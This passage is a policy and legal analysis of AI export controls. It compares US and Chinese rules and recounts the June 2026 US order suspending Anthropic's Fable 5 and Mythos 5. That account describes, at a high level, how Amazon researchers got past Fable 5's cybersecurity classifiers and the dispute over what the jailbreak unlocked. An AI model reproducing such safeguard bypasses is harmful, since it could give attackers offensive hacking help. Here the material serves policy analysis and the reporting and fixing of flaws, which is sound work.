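| Status | In effect on paper from January 2025; BIS never enforced it and removed 4E091 in November 2026 | Draft published in October 2026; registration already compulsory |
| Size or capability | 10^26 training operations | 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking |
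| Training data | No test | Ban for core data, licence for important data |
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence, with exceptions for allies and secure facilities | Licence, automatic for some lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud |
| New open-weight release | Outside the control | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the control | Outside the control |
| Use over the internet | Not covered | Expressly outside |
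| Countries | Three tiers | No tiers, but easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization |

Yuyuan Tantian presents the last row as the main difference, arguing that Washington sorts countries by how far it trusts them and Beijing does not. That is partly fair, but Beijing also sorts countries when it promises easier terms for cooperation among members of one international organisation, and the ministry can still refuse a licence for a particular buyer.

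A bigger difference is whether the thresholds need updating as models advance. If developers keep using more computing power, ordinary models will eventually reach 10^26 operations, and BIS would have had to issue a new rule to raise its threshold. The Chinese ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The top-ten test doesn't need such updates, because the list of leading models changes as new models overtake old ones.

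But a ranking is a poor measure of danger. If American models hold the top ten places, the test does not cover a Chinese model in eleventh place, however capable it is. If progress stopped, the test would continue to cover ten models indefinitely. A developer could also need a licence in March but not in June, because competitors had released better models. And a model that nobody outside the company has seen would not appear on any public ranking, so the developer would have to test it privately and estimate its rank.

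### Hard cases

Thresholds based on training work best when capability comes from one large training run. Distillation instead lets a small model gain capability from a large model's outputs. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of answers, and trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 9 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold. Generating the answers takes about 5 × 10^24 more if the large model has 500 billion active parameters, which brings the total for both steps to about 6 percent of the threshold.

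A regulator could count the large model's training toward the small model's total. The small model would then be over the threshold, but so would any other model that learned from the large one's answers, even a very weak one. China's top-ten test would cover the small model if it scored well enough. It is also unclear under the draft's data rules whether a model counts as trained on core data if it learned from the answers of a model that was.

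Fine-tuning an open model poses a different problem for these controls. Singapore's national AI programme built Sea-Lion V4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. People's Daily reports that its pretraining data totalled 36 trillion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on that much data takes about 7 × 10^24 operations, so neither country's size threshold applies. Even if the model were much larger, further training in Singapore would transfer nothing out of China, because Qwen's weights were already public.

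The draft is less clear about fine-tuning done in China. Suppose a company in Beijing fine-tunes Kimi K3 to read Brazilian invoices and sends the new weights to a bank in São Paulo to run on its own servers. Unlike the original weights, the new ones are not public, and they still have 2.8 trillion parameters. Read literally, the draft seems to require a licence for them, although the bank could download a model of nearly the same general ability for free. The final catalogue could solve this by counting only what the company added.

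Some models become strong by using more computation when they are run. A developer can have a modest model attempt the same problem thousands of times and keep the best answer. A 32-billion-parameter model needs roughly 64 billion operations per token, so 10,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each take 3.2 × 10^19 operations. That is about 22 hours on one H100 at 40 percent utilisation, and probably longer in practice. This computation would not count towards a training threshold, and it is only about a three-millionth of 10^26 operations. The top-ten test may or may not cover such a model, depending on how many attempts the public evaluations allow. Chip controls suit this case better, because the buyer needs the chips every time it uses the model in this way.

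It is unclear whether export controls would still apply to a model's weights after they leaked. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. LLaMA was far too small to meet either country's thresholds, but the same thing could happen to a controlled model. The American exclusion for published technology applies only if the public is free to pass the file on as well as able to get it. That is arguably not true of a stolen file, so giving it to a foreigner could still be an unlicensed export. The Chinese exclusion covers technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers "and other means", which could be read to include a leak. Neither government could recall the copies, but either could punish the thief, and perhaps the company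 if poor security broke a licence condition.

### Whether to exempt open weights

The practical argument for exempting open weights is that export licensing can do little to control who receives a file once it is public. BIS can allow a shipment to Tokyo and refuse one to Shanghai, but a developer that posts weights on a website makes them available in both cities. The government can realistically decide only whether to allow publication. A ban would restrict access in the developer's own country as much as abroad, and in the United States it would raise free-speech objections, as export rules on encryption code did in the 1990s.

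Supporters of open models also point to their benefits. People's Daily describes companies that start from a free model instead of paying to train one, and users with strict privacy needs who run it on their own servers. Outside researchers can examine an open model much more closely than a closed one. The strategic argument is that a country gains influence over standards and customers when developers abroad build on its models, and that if it stops publishing them, those developers may build on a rival's. Both governments have reason to care about this, which may explain why such different administrations arrived at similar exemptions.

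The main argument against the exemption is that it favours the riskiest kind of transfer. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the developer in the earlier example needed a licence to give its weights to one Polish bank with good security, but not to publish them for everybody. A company facing a refusal could in principle publish the weights instead, though few would want to give away a product that cost so much to train. The developer also cannot withdraw published copies if someone later finds a dangerous use for them.

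The tension is sharpest in the Chinese draft. According to Xie and Huang, the ministry wants to keep technology for generating malicious code away from "non-state actors". The draft bans the export of that technology and restricts the export of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model may be able to do both, and an open release would make it available to those actors. The ministry could treat a model with strong enough hacking abilities as prohibited technology, for which no licence, automatic or otherwise, is available. But the draft does not make clear when a general ability counts as a listed technology, which a developer would need to know before publishing a model.

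Automatic licensing gives the Chinese government a record of each covered release and a procedure it could later make stricter, neither of which the American exemption provided. The ministry describes the process as close to "report and export immediately", so it is unlikely to involve much scrutiny for now. In the summer, before the draft appeared, Gradient Flow advised keeping a backup provider for any product that depends on a Chinese open model, which still seems sensible.

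The case for exempting open models from export controls depends mostly on what the best open models can do. In January 2025, BIS could point to a gap between open and closed models and treat publication as a tolerable risk. If an open model has the abilities that led a government to control closed weights, the exemption defeats much of the control's purpose. The government would then have to restrict publication or accept that licences for closed weights mainly protect the developer's lead.

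## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Both are closed-weight, so customers could use them only over the internet.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse. When a classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected companies find and fix flaws in their own software before hackers get similar tools.

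Glasswing members had been using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, since April. Some accounts of the order confuse Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, but the government's letter named only the two June models.

Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks of Fable 5, meaning ones that unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without finding any, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

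Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and officials were uneasy about who had access to Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off one such company soon after the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

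### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to get past some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

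It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

On Friday 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Calls through the day did not resolve the matter, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model anywhere or to let any foreign person use it, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

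The letter cited two powers. One is an ECRA provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used it before, according to an expert quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. The other is the EAR rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that such users might obtain the models. Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind, and that the order covered Canadians as well as Chinese. Lawyers also dispute whether using a model over the internet is an export.

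Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered some people inside the United States, such as a French tourist in Chicago. A passport check would have wrongly shut out permanent residents. Anthropic may also know nothing about the people who use products that other businesses build on Fable 5. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone, but its other models remained available.

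The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models in the shutdown while it was still evaluating them for danger.

### What each side said the evidence showed

Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything public about it was second-hand, and that much of it came from people with a stake in the outcome. The letter, which Bloomberg published the next day, established what the order required but not what Amazon had found.

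David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its AI and crypto czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly issued the order.

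BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI, the civilian body in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. He did not say what CAISI had found.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

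On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models and reported that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

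Anthropic's tests are the most specific evidence that either side has made public. If they are right, the order did not keep the abilities in Amazon's report away from anyone, since a foreign military could get them by downloading Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, so they could not rule out that a more determined attacker would get further with the same technique, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

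Some outside experts supported Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and described the prompts as defensive security work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the order, though most of them had presumably not seen Amazon's report. Not all of this opinion was independent, because Anthropic had brought in a well-known bug hunter to assess Amazon's concerns.

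The government could reject Anthropic's comparison with other models. An official told Axios, according to Nolan, that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. On that view, a small weakness in the safeguards matters because of the capabilities they restrict, even if the first person to exploit it gets nothing new from the model. Anthropic instead judged the jailbreak by what it had actually produced.

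The two sides also disagree about how they dealt with each other. Unnamed people made most of these claims, many of which appear in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

| Claim | Who makes it | What others say |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and five other companies found it too | Apparently administration officials, in Fox Business | Anthropic says it gave access only to routine defensive work |
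| Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak | Sacks | A source close to Anthropic says it never refused |
| Officials gave 90 minutes' notice and no details | Sources close to Anthropic | Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them |
| Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | An official, who says the company told the government this | A source close to Anthropic denies it and says executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
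| The government had approved Fable 5's release | One person close to Anthropic, in Dawn | Anthropic's own statement says only that the government helped test the safeguards |

The most serious and least supported allegation is that a China-linked group accessed Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person in reporting that the White House acted partly because it suspected this. Albergotti does not name the group, say how it gained access or make clear whether it used Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which had been out for only four days. Anthropic says the White House never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. According to Nolan, the group used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered, but Albergotti did not report that.

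### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a second letter that removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed "diversion risks" and that Lutnick now considered the safeguards appropriate.

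The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government's main worry was who had access, because it could list a hundred organisations by name but could not list all the users of Fable 5.

A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When Anthropic announced the end of the requirement, it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. That access no longer required a licence, so the government seems to have kept some informal say over who could use the model.

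### The terms of the settlement

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter tied the lifting of the restrictions to Anthropic's agreement to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

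Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with them. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse with them before publication. It promised dedicated research teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing. The company describes the industry standard it wants to develop as voluntary, but Lutnick's letter makes Anthropic's own cooperation much less voluntary.

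The technical fix was a new classifier trained on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish a rate.

Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people. Suppose 100 out of a million coding sessions involve the jailbreak, and the classifier catches 99 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 sessions, it interrupts about 10,000 innocent sessions, or roughly 100 for every attempt it stops. Users in those sessions get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of the model they chose.

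Anthropic's classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful and requests that could serve either attack or defence. They also deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got past the blocks only for requests in that margin. It also says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, the case for the order looks weaker, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

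Neither side had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The current proposal scores four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
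- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on capability gain and breadth. It might score high on ease, since it consisted largely of asking the model to fix some code. The overall result would depend on how the scale weighs the four scores. The announcement did not include those weights or the score at which a government should act. A scale like this might have made the argument on 12 June more precise, but the two sides would still have had to agree on the scores.

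### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm from the order "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set it aside, partly on the grounds that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. It also said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

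The government lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once it had its access back. Federal courts generally do not decide disputes that have ended, although they make exceptions for some that are likely to recur and end too quickly to be litigated. Legion did not test whether its case qualified, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

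### Kessler's testimony

Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July to ask for more money. The prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), covers fines, tariffs and foreign software in cars. It does not mention Anthropic, but committee members brought up the order.

S&P Global (2026) reports Kessler as saying that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't require their formal sign-off. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a worldwide licence requirement with less consultation than it would need to consider a single application under that requirement. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether Jassy's warning had prompted the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but said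 the decision "wasn't based on a phone call."

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, ECRA requires before the government controls an emerging technology. Kessler's later answer about review left part of this question open, because it covers is-informed letters in general and Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology provision. The four members also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had judged them by the same standard.

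At the hearing, Jayapal objected to ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the President's June executive order.

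The Republicans' objections were mostly about BIS's priorities. The agency wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. Bill Huizenga asked why it had not acted on a letter from four committee chairmen about high-risk sectors such as chipmaking equipment. Legis1 reports that he also pressed Kessler on guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips after obtaining them through smuggling or loopholes. Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that when a member asked whether the administration would set public, industry-wide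 rules for evaluating frontier models, he said, "I think that's going to happen."

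## Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic named two legal powers but did not explain how they applied to models that customers use only over the internet, so lawyers have had to reconstruct the government's argument. That argument needs roughly four steps:

1. The model is an item subject to the EAR.
2. Giving a foreign person access to the model releases it to that person.
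3. Releasing an item to a foreign person is an export.
4. The powers cited in the letter allow BIS to require a licence for that export anywhere in the world.

The step from access to release is the weakest, but the other steps also have gaps, some of which would affect even a better-drafted order.

### Whether a model is an item

A model is not a physical article, so it can only be an item under the EAR if it is software or technology. *Part 772*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of EAR definitions, defines technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development, production, use or repair of an item. A note lists "models" among the forms technology can take, along with blueprints and formulae. Mayer Brown traces the word to at least 1996, when it presumably meant things like scale models and equations, so it may help the government less than it appears to.

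The definition also depends on what the information is for. Drawings for a milling machine are necessary to make that machine, but it is harder to name an item that Fable 5 is necessary for. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name one.

The weights are an easier fit. Nobody can run the model without them, so they are arguably information necessary for the use of software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classed weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". The weights don't have to be on the control list to be subject to the EAR, because BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers nearly everything in the United States. So the government can probably show that Anthropic holds an item subject to the EAR, but that item is a file that Anthropic's customers never receive.

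Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exception for published software and technology. Selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one is a recognised way to publish, and Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 to the general public for three days before the order. However, subscribers received replies rather than the model itself, and the exception applies only if the public is free to pass the material on. The exception doesn't cover Mythos 5, because Anthropic offered that model only to selected companies.

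The exception creates a dilemma for the government over Fable 5. If selling access counts as releasing the model, Anthropic released it to everyone who signed up, which looks a lot like publishing it. Otherwise, Anthropic has neither published the model nor released it to foreign customers. The government's best answer is probably that Anthropic never offered the model "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", because its terms of service limit what customers may do.

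### Whether access releases the model

Part 734 has different tests for people abroad and people in the United States. Sending an item out of the country is an export, whoever receives it. Inside the country, an export generally requires releasing technology or source code to a foreign person. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter relied on both tests.

When a nurse in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, her prompt travels to a server, which runs the model and sends back text. The weights do not cross the border. For an Indian student in Ohio, the issue is whether the same exchange reveals technology or source code to the student, who sees neither the weights nor the code that runs them.

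When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the definition of a release in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology or software is not a release, because such access does not reveal anything. BIS was probably thinking of someone who has permission to open a file but never opens it. An Anthropic customer has less access than that, since the account provides no way to open the model file. But the customer does actually use the model, so the 2016 explanation doesn't settle the question by itself.

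The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, which is another problem for the government. Weights resemble object code in some ways, since they are billions of numbers that a computer processes and people cannot read. If they are object code, Anthropic could give them to a French employee in San Francisco without exporting anything, although emailing them to Paris would still be an export. To restrict such sharing inside the United States, the government needs the weights to count as technology, which the rule does cover.

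Under ECRA, an export "includes" both shipping an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The word "includes" may leave BIS room to add other acts. But BIS's own regulation lists what an export "means", and remote use of a model is not on the list. BIS could try to amend the regulation, but a private letter to one company does not amend it.

The letter apparently did not use what may be the government's best textual argument, which is based on a provision on software keys that BIS adopted in December 2024. Software keys let a customer use a program. A key now needs the same authorisation as the program it unlocks, and if BIS later imposes a licence requirement on the program, new keys need a licence too. Anthropic's business customers also have keys, which are strings of characters that identify the account when their software sends a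 prompt. On this argument, issuing a key to a company in Toronto legally counts as sending that company the model.

BIS seems to have written the provision for customers who receive a copy of the program, because it refers to "the initial export of the software" together with its key. If the provision also applied to online services, a foreign customer could need a licence for a login whenever the underlying program needed one. That would reverse what BIS had been telling cloud companies since 2009.

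### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS has answered similar questions in three advisory opinions, which are letters to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. In the first (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009), BIS advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. Sending the user controlled software or a non-public technical manual would be an export. BIS also advised that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

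The 2011 opinion was about a cloud company's foreign staff, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its servers. Export Law Blog quotes BIS's answer that the company was not the exporter and so was not making a deemed export to its network administrators. The opinion is less helpful to Anthropic, because the weights belong to Anthropic rather than to a customer, and Anthropic decides whether to show them to an employee.

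The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the opinion closest to the Anthropic case. The company that requested it wanted to let customers use applications in the cloud without downloading them, including encryption software that some foreign governments could not receive without a licence. The opinion concluded that this was not an export of software, even when those governments used it. The foreign user sends data to an American server, which processes it and sends the result back, as happens with a prompt and a reply.

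These opinions do not bind BIS to treat AI models the same way. Each depends on the facts the company gave, and under Part 734 nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. But all three were still on BIS's website when it wrote to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown, and companies had relied on them widely. In the 2016 rule, BIS also stated that the EAR "do not control services as such", except for certain activities of US persons and the servicing of an item involved in a violation. In November 2026, five months after the letter, BIS still tied its new rule on rented computing power to the movement and use of chips rather than declaring remote access an export.

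The best reason to treat AI models differently from ordinary cloud software is that they supply much more of the result. A cloud software customer usually provides the data, and the program transforms it. A Fable 5 customer can type one line and get back a thousand lines of working code, most of it based on what the model learned in training. BIS also left open the possibility of different treatment in 2014, when it added that "there may be export of technology" even when there is no export of software.

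### Distillation and the output theory

The government has two ways to argue that something controlled does reach the user.

One argument for treating access as an export is that it allows distillation. If a laboratory can train its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers, access is arguably a slow way of transferring Fable 5. Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to argue this, and responds by comparing the model's answers to object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct approximate source code from object code, but BIS still does not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a release of the source code. It is hard to see why access to a model should count as an export just because someone could copy the model through its answers.

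The argument also covers too many people, because an ordinary user receives too little text to copy a model. Suppose a laboratory needs 10 billion tokens of answers to make a useful copy. A heavy user who receives 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 words, would need nearly 1,400 years to collect them. Two thousand accounts working at that rate would need about 250 days. The risk of distillation could therefore justify limits on volume or checks for coordinated accounts, but it is little reason to require a licence for a nurse in Toronto. Distillation would also give the laboratory different weights, and usually only part of the original model's ability.

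Rozenshtein's output theory avoids most of these difficulties. On this theory, a reply can itself be technology if it contains information necessary for the development or use of an item that the EAR cover. The reply either leaves the United States or reaches a foreign person inside the country, so nobody has to argue that the user received the model. The theory also fits the sentence that BIS added to its 2014 opinion.

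A model's reply explaining how to build a hacking tool could be controlled technology. Since 2022 the control list has covered technology for developing "intrusion software", which is roughly software that defeats a computer's protections to extract data or change how a program runs. The entry excludes vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents, so a bug report written for the software's maintainers might not be controlled. A reply that only repeats published information would fall outside the EAR.

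Anthropic could argue that it does not export the replies. BIS concluded in its 2009 opinion that a provider doing computing for a foreign customer was not the exporter of the results when the user exported them. But that customer had supplied the data, and the provider could not see what the customer was running. Anthropic's model writes the reply, and Anthropic runs classifiers on the exchange, so BIS could reasonably treat Anthropic differently.

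The theory still doesn't support the government's order. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter required a licence for the two models and did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. Most outputs contain nothing BIS controls. An order based on outputs would presumably require Anthropic to block certain kinds of output for certain users.

Rozenshtein sees a possible justification for going further if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous outputs. The legal question would then depend heavily on the factual dispute about Amazon's jailbreak. If the safeguards stopped nearly all controlled outputs, a ban on every foreign user would be much broader than the problem. Even if they stopped few, BIS would be restricting access because of outputs that the model had not yet produced. That is close to the "potential access" that BIS said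 in 2016 was not a release.

### The two powers cited in the letter

Even if using a model over the internet counts as an export, the government still needs the legal power to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, as published on FindLaw, requires the Commerce Secretary to establish controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. These can include interim controls, and the section gives the example of telling someone that an export needs a licence. An is-informed letter is therefore one method Congress had in mind. The section doesn't list target countries. The Secretary must consider restricted destinations and likely end users when setting the level of control, but could in principle require a licence for every destination.

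But the power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Identifying a technology requires an interagency process with public notice and comment. The agencies must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, whether controls would harm its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on which emerging technologies to identify, and its list of possibilities included neural networks and deep learning. But this was only a request for advice, made long before anyone had built a model like Fable 5.

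The government can reply that an interim control is pointless if it has to wait for public comments. This is a fair point about the provision's purpose, since a dangerous new model could spread during the consultation. But "interim" can just as easily refer to the period between identifying a technology and publishing the final regulation. That reading fits the text better, because Congress made interim controls and published regulations subject to the same identification requirement.

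The second power has no such process. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets the agency require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users. It applies to China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and countries under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea.

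A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian agency, so it seems to fall under a different section. A military-intelligence use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of a military-intelligence user. Searching a power company's software for flaws may not be such a use, but the government could rely on the user's identity instead.

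Its answer to the problem of geography would be that a GRU officer can open an account from Toronto under a false name. If Anthropic cannot tell the officer from the nurse, any foreign account carries some risk of diversion. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on this basis. The argument would also apply to accounts held by Americans at home, since a GRU officer could use a stolen American identity just as well, yet the order did not require a licence for them.

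According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS normally uses is-informed letters to require a licence for dealings with specific parties, often Chinese buyers of chips or chipmaking equipment, and often follows the letters with public restrictions. A letter naming a few suspected front companies would have been much closer to that practice.

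Section 4817 could therefore support a worldwide requirement if the government had properly identified the technology. Section 744.22 doesn't require that identification, but it covers only a risk involving certain countries. Citing both sections together doesn't obviously fix either problem.

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to stop Anthropic from serving foreign spies, it had a better option under ECRA, which also lets the government control what US persons do for foreign military-intelligence services. BIS issued a rule in 2021 to implement this power, which can cover a service even when nothing is exported. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned cloud companies that the same section of the EAR could apply to them if they knowingly helped certain missile or weapons programmes. But this power would not justify cutting off Canadians generally.

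Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models in a temporary classification, 0Y521, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Other developers could then see the rule and prepare for it. The classification would help establish that a model is a controlled item, but BIS would still have to show that giving someone access to the model counts as exporting it.

### Why sanctions law covers cloud services

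American sanctions law covers services sold over the internet. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers it, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict dealings with foreign countries and persons after declaring a national emergency. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of someone in Iran using an American cloud program. OFAC treats this as the export of a service, even though BIS does not treat it as an export of software. OFAC's sanctions on Russia also cover certain "cloud-based services", according to Harvard Law Review.

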